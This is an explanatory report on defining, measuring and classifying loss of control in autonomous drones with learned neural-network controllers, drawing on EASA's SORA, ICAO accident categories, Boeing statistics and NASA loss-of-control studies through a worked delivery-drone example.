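# Loss of Control in Learned Autonomous Systems: Defining, Classifying and Guarding Against the Hazard

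## Hazards, controllers and what learning changes

Loss of control means that the person or system steering a machine can no longer keep it within safe limits. For example, a car may skid on ice, an airliner may stall, or a drone may drift off its route and not respond to the pilot's commands. Aviation and other safety-critical fields define loss of control, classify its causes and limit how often it may happen. They developed most of their practices for machines whose control rules were written by engineers. Engineers and regulators now also have to assess vehicles and robots whose controllers get their behaviour from machine learning.

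Drones are a good example of this because European drone regulation relies heavily on the idea of control. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for flights that are too risky for the lightest rules but not risky enough for full aircraft certification. In EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which contains the current edition of SORA, an operation is always either "in control" or in "loss of control", and much of the method serves to keep it in control.

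### The feedback loop

A car's cruise control shows how most automatic machines work. The driver sets a speed of 100 km/h. A sensor measures the car's speed, a controller compares it with the setting and works out how far to open the throttle, and an actuator (here a small motor) moves the throttle. The car, which is the controlled machine, speeds up or slows down, and the sensor measures again. When the road starts to climb, the car slows, and the controller opens the throttle further until the speed recovers. It responds only to the drop in speed and needs no information about the hill. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a typical autonomous machine in much the same terms, with communications added.

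A cruise control can fail to hold a car's speed because the sensor misreads or the throttle sticks. It can also fail when every part is working, if the car reaches a state the controller cannot correct. On a long, steep descent, for example, a simple cruise control closes the throttle fully, as it should, but the car still gains speed because the controller cannot brake.

### Learned controllers and the example drone

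An engineer can write cruise control as a one-line rule that opens the throttle wider the further the speed falls below the setting. Rules for a multirotor, an aircraft lifted by several propellers, are harder to write because each change of propeller speed can alter height, tilt and heading together, and the response varies with wind and load. Engineers do write multirotor controllers by hand, but they can also train one.

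A learned controller is often a neural network, a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. One way to set the parameters is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. A training program uses the network to fly a simulated drone and scores each stretch of flight. This score, called the reward, rises when the drone holds its route and falls when it lurches or crashes. The program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and repeats this over a very large number of simulated flights. Nobody writes the rule by which the trained network turns sensor readings into propeller commands.

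A frozen controller's parameters stay fixed during operation, so the network that flies is the one the engineers tested. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while it operates, perhaps to compensate for a worn propeller. Tests before take-off therefore describe only the network it starts with, which may differ from the one in use at landing.

The worked example is a multirotor delivery drone 2.5 m across with a top speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h). Its flight controller is a neural network that the makers trained by reinforcement learning and froze before the first delivery. They also want a later version to adapt in flight. The size is the diagonal distance between blade tips, which is EASA's convention for multirotors. The speed is the highest airspeed the design allows anyone to command, even if a particular flight needs less.

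The aircraft's size, speed and surroundings come from an example in EASA's guidance. The example is an operation at SAIL III, the third of SORA's six specific assurance and integrity levels. EASA describes operations at this level as medium risk. It doesn't specify the aircraft type, mission or controller, so those details, and the limits on the flight, are assumptions for illustration.

The drone carries parcels from a depot at the edge of a town to collection points in nearby villages. A remote pilot follows each flight on a screen and can order the drone to return or land, but does not normally steer it. The conditions in which an authority has approved a system to work are its operating domain. EASA expects an operator's first plan to cover the place, the maximum height and speed, whether the pilot keeps the aircraft in sight, the type of aircraft, and limits on weather and time of day.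 For the delivery drone the domain looks like this:

| Condition | Limit for the example drone |
|---|---|
| Ground below | Fewer than 500 people per km² |
| Airspace | Uncontrolled, away from aerodromes |
| Height | Up to 100 m above the ground |
| Supervision | One remote pilot per drone, beyond visual line of sight |
| Light and weather | Daylight; wind up to 10 m/s; no icing or thunderstorms |
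| Load | One parcel of up to 5 kg, no dangerous goods |
| Surrounding area | Mostly rural and suburban, on average 1,000 to 4,000 people per km²; no large outdoor gatherings within 1 km |

While an operating domain describes the world around the machine, a safe set contains the states of the machine itself from which it can still avoid danger. Control engineers have traditionally tried to guarantee that a system that starts inside this set stays there. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, gives the example of a four-rotor drone that does not hit the ceiling. The safe set depends on speed as well as position. A drone hovering one metre below the ceiling is inside the set, but a drone climbing at 10 m/s at the same height is already outside it, because it cannot stop within a metre. The delivery drone can therefore leave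 its safe set while well within its operating domain, on a calm, bright morning.

### Cause, hazard and harm

Safety engineers need a narrower meaning of "hazard" than the everyday one, which covers anything dangerous. EASA defines a hazard as "a potentially unsafe condition" that can result from failures, errors, external events or a mixture of them. The hazard comes after its cause and before any harm. If a violent gust makes a drone lose control and injure someone on the ground, the gust is the cause, the loss of control is the hazard, and the injury is the harm.

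A disturbance can occur without a loss of control, and a loss of control without an injury. A drone hit by a gust may stay under control, or it may tumble and land in an empty field. An operator who recorded only injuries would count both flights as successes. Counting losses of control gives an earlier warning and usually more events to learn from.

Engineers draw the sequence as a bow-tie, with the hazard as the knot in the middle. Lines fan out to the causes on the left and the possible harms on the right. Barriers drawn across these lines represent measures that interrupt the sequence. Those on the left make the hazard less likely, and those on the right make harm less likely or less severe once the hazard has occurred.

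On the delivery drone's bow-tie, the causes on the left include gusts, a motor failure, the loss of satellite positioning and a bad command from the neural network. Barriers on this side include a wind check before take-off to guard against gusts and a spare motor in case one fails. Contingency procedures, the planned responses to an abnormal situation, are also on the left. JARUS (2019), the group of aviation authorities that wrote SORA, lists returning home, switching to manual control and landing at a site chosen in advance. Emergency measures are on the right of the knot, such as an immediate landing, a system that ends the flight and perhaps a parachute. The harms at the far right, in SORA's terms, are the deaths of uninvolved people on the ground or in other aircraft.

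Documents differ in what they call a hazard. Denney, Pai and Johnson explain in *Towards a Rigorous Basis for Specific Operations Risk Assessment of UAS* that, in general bow-tie usage, a hazard is a normal and often desirable activity, such as flying drones near an airport, and the "top event" at the centre is the moment when control over it is lost. The first edition of SORA put "UAS operation out of control" at the centre and called that the hazard (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system). SORA's usage suits the delivery drone better, since flying parcels is the drone's purpose. In both usages, causes are also called "threats".

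Bow-ties have limits. *Summary of SRM methodologies and Tools* (2025), from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, recommends them for simple explanation and for applications of up to intermediate complexity. Denney and colleagues point out that the diagrams treat causes as independent. However, a single storm can bring gusts, wet sensors and a poor radio link within the same minute. Barriers also have weaknesses, which Denney and colleagues call escalation factors. For example, returning home is a good response to many problems, but if the drone navigates by satellite, radio interference can both cause the problem and prevent the drone from finding its way home.

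### Integrity and assurance

A safeguard shown on a diagram may not work in practice, so SORA grades each one on integrity, which is how well it reduces the risk, and assurance, which is how certain one can be that it does. JARUS described these more plainly as "safety gain" and "method of proof".

Suppose the delivery drone has an excellent parachute. Assurance is low if the operator only declares that the parachute works, medium if there is supporting evidence, typically from tests, and high if the authority, or a body it designates, verifies the claim. EASA's scheme grades both the parachute itself and the assurance, and overall robustness equals the lower grade. An excellent parachute backed only by a declaration is therefore rated low, as a poor parachute would be.

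This can look harsh on good engineering, but the alternative is to give credit for quality that nobody outside the company can check. The gap between how good a learned controller is and what can be proved about it can be very wide.

### Why a learned controller strains the method

In ordinary safety engineering, engineers identify the hazards, derive written requirements from them, build the system and then verify each requirement. For the cruise control, one requirement might be that the throttle closes when the driver brakes. A reviewer can find, read and test the lines of code responsible. The drone's response to a gust depends on all its network's parameters together, so no specific lines of code determine it, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing by reading the parameters.

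According to the National Academies, data take the place of the missing specification for components that learn from examples, and this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the response to a situation between two training examples should lie between the two correct responses. Some learning algorithms do not reliably behave that way. In reinforcement learning, the simulator and the reward largely take the place of examples, and they leave the same kind of gaps. For example, a reward that penalises crashes does not specify how close to a wall is too close.

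A learned controller can also do harm when no part is broken. The cruise control on its steep descent had the same weakness, but an engineer could read its rule and predict the problem. Suppose the drone meets an unusual pair of gusts and the network commands too steep a tilt, even though the sensors are accurate, the motors respond correctly and the processor computes the formula correctly. EASA's definition of a hazard covers this case because it includes errors and external events. Its definition of a failure does not, because a failure leaves a component unable to function as intended, and errors may cause failures but do not count as failures themselves. To meet one of EASA's containment criteria, for example, a designer may show that no probable single failure could carry the aircraft out of its approved volume, but the designer could check every component this way without discovering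 the problem with the gusts.

Reinforcement learning adds to this concern. The National Academies credit it with finding highly effective controllers for complex machines, which is the reason to use it, but warn that such controllers may behave unstably and crash. In an unstable loop, each correction overshoots and requires a larger one in the opposite direction. A controller may fly well for hours before it meets the conditions that trigger this instability.

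The controller's performance outside its training conditions is unknown until someone tests it. Engineers call it distribution shift when the situations in operation differ from those in training. For the drone, this could happen because the training flights included few crosswinds near the 10 m/s limit, or because the simulator modelled the airflow around buildings incorrectly. A rare situation could also become common, for example when a new customer starts sending parcels that hang off-centre. All of these can occur inside the approved operating domain, so approval for a condition does not mean that the training covered it.

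Having the drone reject any flight outside its domain helps, but something has to detect the boundary, and a detector that depends on machine learning will make its own mistakes. For example, the drone's estimate of the wind may be wrong just when the wind is worst. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, therefore call for one argument that the system is safe enough within its defined operating context and another that it remains so outside it, including during unplanned excursions.

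These problems also occur without learning. Conventional software has errors, and conventional controllers meet weather that their designers never considered. Learning changes how much an outsider can establish by analysis. *Science of Safe AI* notes that neural-network controllers are difficult to verify formally (by mathematical proof), and the National Academies find that verification of large networks has to rely on testing instead. Their strongest examples are vision systems, and a flight-control network can be much smaller, so proof may establish more about it. Still, the delivery drone's controller could easily have high integrity but low assurance, and SORA's rule uses the lower grade.

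Judging such a drone starts with deciding when control counts as lost, sorting the causes, and setting a tolerable rate of loss that tests can support. The next step is to gather evidence about the controller, first frozen and then adaptive, before designing the run-time monitor, the fallback that takes over from the controller, and the containment that limits the damage. It is worth asking how much of the method carries over to general-purpose AI agents only after these steps.

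## Deciding when control counts as lost

Pilots usually report a loss of control when their aircraft does not respond as they expected. Kwatny, Dongmo and colleagues point out in *Aircraft Accident Prevention* that expectations vary with experience, so one pilot may call an event a loss of control when another would not. The delivery drone's remote pilot, who does not normally steer, has even less basis for judging. If the operator is to count losses of control, two people reading the same flight log need to agree on whether one occurred.

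### Loss of control as an accident category

Airline safety has a standard definition of loss of control. ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a government and industry body, set up a team to give accident and incident records a common vocabulary. ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) defines loss of control in flight (LOC-I) as "loss of aircraft control while, or deviation from intended flightpath, in flight".

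ICAO narrows the definition of loss of control in flight (LOC-I) by describing it as an extreme form of deviation from the intended flight path and limiting it to flights in which the aircraft went out of control. Without these limits, the definition, taken literally, would include a drone that drifts a metre off its route. Stalls count, as do oscillations caused by a pilot's own corrections. For unmanned aircraft, LOC-I also includes hazardous outcomes in which the aircraft leaves its intended path after losing its datalink, the radio connection to the pilot, whether or not anyone anticipated the loss.

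An aircraft can also crash or go off course while under control. ICAO has a separate category, controlled flight into terrain, for aircraft that hit the ground or an obstacle with no sign of lost control. Another category covers navigation errors, such as a wrongly programmed route or a landing at the wrong aerodrome.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) applies these categories to large commercial jets, except those built in China and the former Soviet Union. From 2016 to 2025, LOC-I accounted for 428 of the 1,115 deaths on board (38%), more than any other category, but for only 6 of the 31 fatal accidents. That is about 71 deaths per accident, compared with 27 in the other fatal accidents. LOC-I accidents and deaths were both higher from 2008 to 2017, when Werfelman (2018), citing an earlier edition of the summary, counted 14 accidents and 1,129 deaths.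 IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted no LOC-I accidents in 2025, according to ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*.

The 38% depends heavily on how officials classify a few crashes. In June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed soon after take-off from Ahmedabad, and only one of the 242 people on board survived, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). Boeing excludes these 241 deaths because the accident's category was still "unknown" when the summary went to press. Including them would raise the LOC-I share to 49% if the crash were classified as a loss of control, and lower it to 32% if it were not.

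Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the same sensitivity. In both, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. The Lion Air crash of October 2018 killed 189 people, as the Flight Safety Foundation reported, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019 killed 157. Boeing's chart lists each accident under one principal category, and its regional tables place Lion Air under loss of control and Ethiopian under system failure. The LOC-I share would be 52% if CAST, which assigns these categories, had classified both as loss of control, and 21% if it had classified both as system failure.

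### Measuring the aircraft's motion

In 2004, Wilborn and Foster proposed a numerical test for loss of control that does not depend on a coder's judgement. Kwatny and colleagues explain that Wilborn and Foster defined five envelopes using recordings from CAST of 24 loss-of-control events, nearly half of which began with a stall. Each envelope is a region on a graph of two quantities, and an aircraft in normal flight should stay inside it.

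| Envelope | Quantities on the graph |
|---|---|
| Adverse aerodynamics | Angle at which the wing meets the air; angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side |
| Unusual attitude | Sideways bank; nose-up or nose-down pitch |
| Structural integrity | Load on the airframe, as a multiple of weight; airspeed |
| Dynamic pitch control | Pitch projected a moment ahead; the pilot's pitch command |
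| Dynamic roll control | Bank projected a moment ahead; the pilot's roll command |

A manoeuvre that leaves three or more envelopes counts as loss of control, and one that leaves two is borderline. Normal manoeuvres rarely leave more than one. An analyst can apply the rule to any good flight recording and see roughly when loss of control began. However, the envelopes and the rule both came from the same 24 events, so the rule's good fit to those events is not an independent test.

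A simulation by Kwatny and colleagues shows why one envelope is not enough. They put a model of a small-scale airliner into a steady turn and held its controls fixed. At 90 feet per second (27 m/s) the aircraft kept turning smoothly. At 87 it began to roll violently from side to side within 20 seconds, but its track stayed well inside the envelope on the adverse-aerodynamics graph. The graph showed a serious problem only at 85, about the stall speed, when the aircraft went into a steep and erratic descent.

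Kwatny and colleagues value the rule for analysing accidents, but object that engineers cannot use it to find weaknesses beforehand, because it does not explain why an aircraft leaves controlled flight or how ice or a jammed control surface would make this more likely. The rule is also hard to apply to the delivery drone. A multirotor can fly sideways on purpose, so an airliner's limit on sideways airflow would mean little, and someone would have to draw new envelopes from multirotor records. None of the five graphs includes position, and two of them compare the aircraft's motion with the pilot's command. On the drone, the network issues the commands, so if it orders too steep a tilt and the drone obeys, the motion and the command still agree.

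To look ahead as well as back, Kwatny and colleagues define loss of control through the safe set. Let C be the states within the aircraft's approved limits, where a state includes its position, speed and attitude. The safe set S is the part of C from which the aircraft can stay within those limits indefinitely:

S = {x₀ in C : some available control keeps x(t) in C for all t ≥ 0}

Here x₀ is the present state and x(t) is the state after time t. An aircraft that is in C but not in S is still within every limit, but no pilot or controller can prevent it from crossing one. Strictly speaking, it is already out of control. A pilot or controller may be able to bring it back after it crosses the limit, so an aircraft can be out of control and still recoverable.

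This definition requires an accurate model of the aircraft, including its behaviour outside normal flight. It also assumes the best available control, and the drone's network may do worse. So a drone can be inside S while its network is steering it towards the edge. An intervention could still prevent it from crossing the limit, but only before it leaves S.

### SORA's two states

SORA applies the term to a whole operation, including the crew and their procedures. In the edition that EASA adopted in 2025, an operation is in control when the remote crew can manage the situation without putting anyone on the ground or aboard a crewed aircraft in immediate danger. This covers both normal flight and an "abnormal situation", in which the standard procedures no longer work but nobody is in immediate danger, for example when a motor loses some of its power. The crew then use a contingency procedure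 to return to normal or end the flight safely.

Control of the operation is lost if the outcome "highly relies on providence", meaning luck, or if no contingency procedure can handle the situation.

EASA ties these states to volumes of airspace. The drone's normal route lies inside the flight geography, which could be a corridor between the depot and a village. The contingency volume surrounds the flight geography. A drone that enters it is always in an abnormal situation, and the crew must bring it back or land it. The two volumes together form the operational volume, and a drone that leaves it has entered loss of control. The ground risk buffer is a strip of land beyond the operational volume where an escaping drone should come down.

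Loss of control can also happen inside the operational volume. EASA counts cases where a drone leaves its route and crashes because the pilot cannot control it, and any unplanned use of the flight termination system.

The contingency volume has to be large enough for the contingency procedure to work. Suppose the delivery drone's procedure is to brake to a hover and fly back. The drone needs a distance of

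d = vτ + v²/2a

where v is its speed towards the edge, τ the delay before it starts to brake, and a its deceleration. Take a delay of 1 second, a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a contingency volume 40 m wide. A drone that enters at 15 m/s stops after 37.5 m, just inside the outer edge. At 20 m/s it needs 60 m and overshoots by 20 m. These figures ignore wind and position errors, for which EASA expects an additional margin.

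This procedure therefore can't save the drone if it enters the contingency volume at 20 m/s, even though the drone won't cross the outer edge for about another two seconds. If a sudden headwind happens to stop it in time, the outcome has relied on providence. SORA's wording and the safe set lead to much the same conclusion here, but the safe set also provides a calculation.

An operator could make losses of control look rarer by drawing a larger operational volume. However, a larger volume may take in a housing estate, which could raise the ground risk because that depends partly on the population density below the volume and its buffer.

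SORA 2.0, the previous version, had a third condition, which EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) gives as "when there is grave and imminent danger of fatalities". The 2025 edition drops this from the list, but its definition of "in control" excludes any operation that puts people in immediate danger. Suppose the drone descends smoothly towards a collection point where children are playing, and nobody can stop it in time. Under SORA 2.0, this counts as a loss of control because it meets the third condition. Under the 2025 edition, an assessor has to reach the same conclusion from the definition of "in control", or argue that only luck can prevent an injury. EASA's *Specific operation risk assessment* (2023), a presentation on the draft, described the new version as fully compatible with the old one except on containment, so EASA probably did not intend the rewording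 to change many verdicts.

The definition still caused confusion. In 2024 EASA consulted on a method for showing that drones at SAIL V and VI, the two highest levels, are safe enough. Several comments in EASA's *Comment-Response Document* were questions about what loss of control of an operation meant. One commenter, S. Pizziol, suggested copying in the new SORA wording with its examples of crashes and unplanned terminations. EASA agreed, even though SORA 2.0 was still the legal reference.

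### Cars and weapons

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, treats control as a matter of degree. Engineers imagine a malfunction, such as unintended braking on a motorway, and estimate how likely the driver and other people nearby are to avoid harm. They grade this "controllability" from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). As a rule of thumb, at least 99% of drivers should be able to avoid harm at C1 and at least 90% at C2. The method relies on a person who is at the wheel and can react within seconds, whereas the delivery drone's pilot is watching a screen some kilometres away and the people below have no controls.

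For weapons, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, focuses on human judgement over the use of force. It is meant to prevent an "unintended engagement", which is an attack on people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. A missile can do this while flying exactly as its designers intended. Under the directive, an unmanned aircraft with semi-autonomous weapons must also not choose new targets for itself if it loses its communications link.

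### Four flights of the delivery drone

Consider four flights by the delivery drone:

- A gust pushes it into the contingency volume, and it brakes and returns.
- Its parachute opens unexpectedly and its motors stop, and it comes down inside the operational volume.
- It flies smoothly to the wrong place.
- It loses its radio link and lands at a site that the operator chose in advance for this purpose.

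| Flight | LOC-I | Five envelopes | SORA, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strays and returns | Probably not | No, unless the gust throws it about | In control, but abnormal |
| Unplanned parachute descent | Depends on the cause | Depends on its motion beforehand | Loss of control |
| Smooth flight to the wrong place | No, a navigation error | No | Loss of control if it leaves the operational volume, otherwise usually in control |
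| Lost link, planned landing | No | No | In control, but abnormal |

The drone that strays has deviated from its intended path, but not as extremely as ICAO's definition requires, and deviations due to turbulence have their own category. Under SORA, the drone's return counts as control only because a procedure caused it. If the same drone had entered too fast to stop on its own and a headwind had stopped it, its track on a map might look almost identical, but the operation would have been in loss of control. To tell these flights apart, the operator would need to record the drone's speed and braking as well as its position.

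The parachute descent is SORA's clearest case of lost control, because EASA explicitly names unplanned termination. It counts even if the drone landed softly in a meadow. The LOC-I category is less helpful because the coding depends on why the parachute opened. If a faulty switch released it in calm flight, ICAO's rules for coding causes point to a component failure alone. If the network had already sent the drone tumbling, LOC-I would be the natural choice. The envelopes would probably separate these cases too, since the tumbling drone would exceed several before the parachute opened and the steady one would exceed none. Under SORA, both count as lost control, which suits an authority that wants to know how often drones come down unplanned. An engineer trying to improve the network also needs to know how the descent began.

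The flight to the wrong place is the hardest to judge. The drone moves normally, so the envelopes can't be used to detect the error. ICAO's definition refers to the "intended flightpath" without specifying whose intention matters. If a clerk typed in the wrong village, the drone correctly followed mistaken instructions, but if the network misread its position, the drone flew a path nobody intended. ICAO would probably class both flights as navigation errors.

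Under SORA, whether a drone that lands in the wrong place is out of control depends on where it lands. Landing in a neighbouring village outside the operational volume counts as loss of control, however gentle the landing. Landing at another collection point inside the flight geography does not, provided that the pilot could have redirected the drone and nobody was in danger. If the pilot tried to redirect the drone and it continued anyway, no contingency procedure was working, and loss of control seems the better classification even without a crash. This question matters particularly for learned controllers, which can pursue the wrong target with great skill. Definitions of loss of control in AI policy face the same difficulty.

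Most people would say that a pilot who cannot send commands has lost control, but the technical definitions need not treat the lost link that way. ICAO's note on datalinks applies only when the outcome is hazardous, and a landing at a prepared site is not. SORA's definition fits less neatly, because it requires the remote crew to be able to manage the situation, and this crew can only wait. The sensible reading is that the crew managed it in advance by choosing the site and programming the landing. EASA also accepts that some highly automated drones may fly without allowing a pilot to intervene. The same flight would be a loss of control if the operator had made no plan and the drone had drifted down into an empty field.

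Of these definitions, SORA's suits the operator best. It takes account of location, and it counts a safe outcome as control only if the outcome came from preparation rather than luck. Its main weakness is in cases where the drone flies smoothly to the wrong place within the operational volume, because the classification may then depend on whether anyone tried to intervene. The operator can reduce this problem by logging every landing at an unintended place, however it is classified under SORA, and by recording whether any attempt by the pilot to redirect the drone worked.

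### Hazard, accident type or harm

Airline statistics treat loss of control as a type of accident, while SORA treats it as a hazard, so the two kinds of figures cannot be compared directly. Boeing's six cases are all fatal accidents, so they exclude any stall from which the crew recovered without injury. The delivery drone's operator would count every loss of control, even if the drone came down in a meadow and hurt no one.

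The difference also affects design. In the 2024 consultation, EASA proposed that at SAIL V and VI a failure that brings the drone down inside its operational volume should normally count as "catastrophic", its grade for failures expected to kill at least one person. Pizziol replied that this mixed up two ideas. By his figures, SORA expects about 1,000 losses of control for each death at SAIL III, the delivery drone's level, and about 10 at SAIL V. Another commenter, Michel Allouche, argued that EASA was treating every such crash as fatal, which SORA assumes only at SAIL VI. EASA acknowledged the simplification but kept it because it considered a one-in-ten chance of killing someone too high to say that no death is expected.

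The industry association UAV DACH pointed out that busy airspace alone can put a flight in SAIL V or VI, even if the ground below is closed to the public and an accidental termination would endanger nobody there. EASA partly accepted this and agreed to add an example in which a crash need not count as catastrophic. Its answer supports keeping the hazard separate from the harm, since the same failure in the same drone can be deadly over a town and harmless over a closed site.

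Loss of control could also be a harm in itself, a view that makes most sense for weapons. Someone might object to a machine choosing whom to attack, even if it chose the target a commander would have picked, because nobody exercised judgement over the killing. The argument is much weaker for a parcel drone. People in the villages have good reason to care about being hit, and perhaps about being frightened, but little reason to care whether a network or a pilot held the drone steady.

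For the delivery drone, then, loss of control is best treated as a hazard. Investigators who treat it as an accident type can still help the operator, because they trace each crash back to its causes. In *Aircraft Loss-of-Control Accident Analysis*, Belcastro and Foster found that these accidents result more often from a combination of factors than from one, and concluded that no single measure can prevent them.

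## Sorting the causes

After a loss of control, the operator has to record why it happened, because different causes need different remedies. A worn motor needs replacing, and a pilot who overlooked a wind warning may need more training. Suppose the delivery drone strays into its contingency volume at 15 m/s, the network starts to brake too late, and the drone flies out over a field before it stops. Its sensors, motors and processors all worked. An aviation authority, an accident investigator and a safety engineer would each record the cause differently, and some of their records would barely mention the network.

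### SORA's four groups

SORA sorts the causes of loss of control into four groups: technical issues with the drone, deterioration of the external systems that support it, human error, and adverse operating conditions. Each group has safety objectives that the operator, the designer or someone else has to achieve. EASA lists 17 objectives, and the operation's SAIL determines how robustly the applicant has to meet each one.

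| Group | Example for the delivery drone | Main safety objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Technical issue | A motor loses power | Competent operator, manufacturer and maintenance staff; recognised design standards; safe and reliable design; adequate radio link; inspection of the drone |
| External systems | Satellite positioning drops out | Outside services that are good enough for the operation |
| Human error | A clerk enters the wrong village | Crew coordination; crew fit for duty; automatic protection of flight limits; recovery from mistakes; clear displays and controls |
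| Adverse conditions | Gusts exceed the wind limit | Measurable weather limits; a drone designed for the expected conditions |

Written procedures help with all four groups. SORA 2.0 listed them separately under each, which is partly why it had 24 objectives.

This grouping is practical because it links causes to remedies. Late braking fits best under technical issues, where many of the objectives concern design. But if a gust first pushed the drone off its route, the operator might classify the cause as adverse conditions and lower the wind limit. The drone would then fly on fewer days, but the network would still brake too late. At SAIL III, the authority may accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the design objectives, so the mistake might go unnoticed outside the company.

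Automatic protection of flight limits fits awkwardly in the human-error group. It is placed there because it is meant to stop a pilot from commanding something dangerous, but on the delivery drone the network gives nearly all the commands. A designer could meet the objective as worded by restricting the pilot's commands but not the network's.

### How investigators code accidents

An accident can fall into several occurrence categories at once. For example, if an engine fails and the pilots then lose control, ICAO instructs investigators to code both events.

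As an exception, the investigator codes only the failure if it directly causes the loss of control. Both codes apply when the failure was less severe and the crew lost control afterwards. The aim is probably to reserve LOC-I for aircraft that someone could still have controlled.

Under these rules, the category for failures of anything other than the engines includes "errors or failures in software and database systems". An investigator could therefore treat a bad command from a neural network as a system failure and leave LOC-I out.

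For example, a multirotor that descends too fast can sink into its own downwash, lose lift and drop. Pilots call this a vortex ring, and ICAO's notes place it under LOC-I, explicitly including multirotors. If a human pilot commands the descent, LOC-I is the obvious code. If the network commands exactly the same descent, an investigator has three options:

- Code a system failure only, on the view that a software error directly caused the loss of control.
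- Code LOC-I only, on the view that the network worked as its makers trained it and nothing failed.
- Code both, on the view that the error was minor and the drone was still controllable when it began.

A fleet might have 20 LOC-I crashes a year, 12 because a pilot gave a wrong command and 8 because of the weather. Suppose the operator replaces the pilots with networks that make the same 12 mistakes. If investigators classify those 12 crashes only as software errors, the fleet's LOC-I count falls by 60%, from 20 to 8, although just as many drones crash.

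Ordinary software can cause the same problem. The two 737 MAX crashes, for example, were assigned to different categories. Investigators could also disagree about how to read ICAO's notes. Under the note on controlled flight into terrain, they should use LOC-I when equipment failure causes the loss of control, which is hard to reconcile with the exception.

An analyst who searches both categories will find the crashes. But the system-failure category also covers cracked parts, maintenance mistakes and broken radio links. Without a separate code for software, let alone for learned controllers, the analyst would have to read each report to find the ones that involve a neural network.

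### Causes in combination

Christine Belcastro of NASA and several colleagues have counted loss-of-control accidents more broadly. Belcastro and Foster read the reports on 126 accidents from 1979 to 2009, most of them on airline flights, in which 6,087 people died. They included accidents in which failures or damage impaired the controls, even if the aircraft never moved abnormally. They left out military, private, cargo, charter and corporate flights. They also left out Russian accidents because the reports lacked detail.

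They sorted the contributing factors into three groups. Most accidents involved factors from more than one group, so the counts in the third column add up to more than 126.

| Group | Examples | Accidents involving it | Accidents starting with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse conditions on board | System faults, damage, ice on the wing, wrong crew response | 119 (94%) | 69 |
| External hazards | Wind shear, icing weather, poor visibility | 61 (48%) | 54 |
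| Upsets | Stalls, extreme attitudes, uncontrolled descents | 98 (78%) | 3 |

Belcastro and Foster also ordered the factors by when they occurred. At least two factors were present in 111 of the accidents (88%), and at least three in 71 (56%).

Part of this comes from the way they counted. A stall counts as a factor, although many people would call it the loss of control itself. Icing weather and the ice it leaves on the wing count as two factors. Accidents averaged 2.6 factors, but only 1.8 without the upsets. Combinations of factors were still common, though less so than the headline figures suggest.

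*Aircraft Loss of Control* (Belcastro, 2015) reports similar preliminary results from a larger sample of 275 accidents and incidents from 1996 to 2010, in which 7,185 people on board died. A second factor followed the first in 258 cases, and a third followed in 170. System failures came first in 84 cases and second in 35, while crew errors came first in only 42 and second in 86, so crews often made errors after something else had gone wrong.

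A network that replaces the pilot may well make its mistakes at the same point in the sequence of events as a pilot would. An investigator who stops at the earliest cause would then record a gust or a faulty sensor and miss the network's poor response to it.

One of Belcastro's examples is the Birgenair crash off the Dominican Republic in 1996, which killed 189 people. Ground staff had left the aircraft's airspeed probes uncovered for three or four days, and a blocked probe may have caused the captain's display to show far too high a speed. The autopilot used the same false reading of 350 knots (about 650 km/h) when the true speed was 220 knots (about 410 km/h), so it raised the nose and slowed the aircraft further. The crew received a warning of excessive speed, then one of an imminent stall, and recognised the real problem too late.

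The autopilot's response would have been reasonable if the aircraft had really been flying at 350 knots. Belcastro lists that response as a separate factor, an operational error or inadequacy of the system, between the sensor failure and the crew's confusion. This classification is a useful precedent for a learned controller because the record includes both the false reading and the automation's response to it.

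In 2016 Belcastro, Newman and colleagues published another paper with the main title *Aircraft Loss of Control*, in which they expanded the list of factors and applied it to 278 events. The expanded list has separate entries for errors in system design and software design. They noted that the events included failures of control components that investigators do not usually count as LOC-I, which is the gap that ICAO's exception creates.

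Accident records for small drones are much poorer. *Hazards Identification and Analysis for Unmanned Aircraft System Operations* (Belcastro, Newman and colleagues, 2017) examines 100 mishaps involving civil drones of up to 25 kg, including 35 multirotors. It identifies a loss of control in 38. The primary cause was flight controls in 15 mishaps, the crew in 14 and software in 6, but it remained unknown in 32. Few reports mentioned the wind, so the count of three mishaps attributed to weather is probably too low.

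Three of the study's factors resemble faults of a learned controller: inadequate design or validation of the control system, wrong responses by the control system (including responses to false sensor readings), and software errors that testing should have caught. Each occurred four times. These numbers are too small to establish which problem is most common, and the study did not identify which drones, if any, used a learned controller.

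Bromfield and Landry (2019), in *Loss of Control In Flight (LOC-I)*, go further by listing working automation and failed automation as separate triggers of lost control. The delivery drone's late braking fits the first category. However, their scheme doesn't distinguish between the reasons working automation might give a bad command.

### Tracing an unsafe command

Engineers can look for such reasons before an accident with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It comes from an accident model called STAMP, in which accidents result from inadequate control, whether or not a part breaks. An analysis has four steps:

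1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the delivery drone, one loss is the death of someone on the ground, and one hazard is flight outside the operational volume.
2. They draw the control structure. The network controls the motors and receives sensor readings. The remote pilot supervises the whole drone, including the network, through a screen and a few commands.
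3. They take each command and work out when it would be unsafe.
4. They look for the reasons why each unsafe command could occur, and for reasons why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

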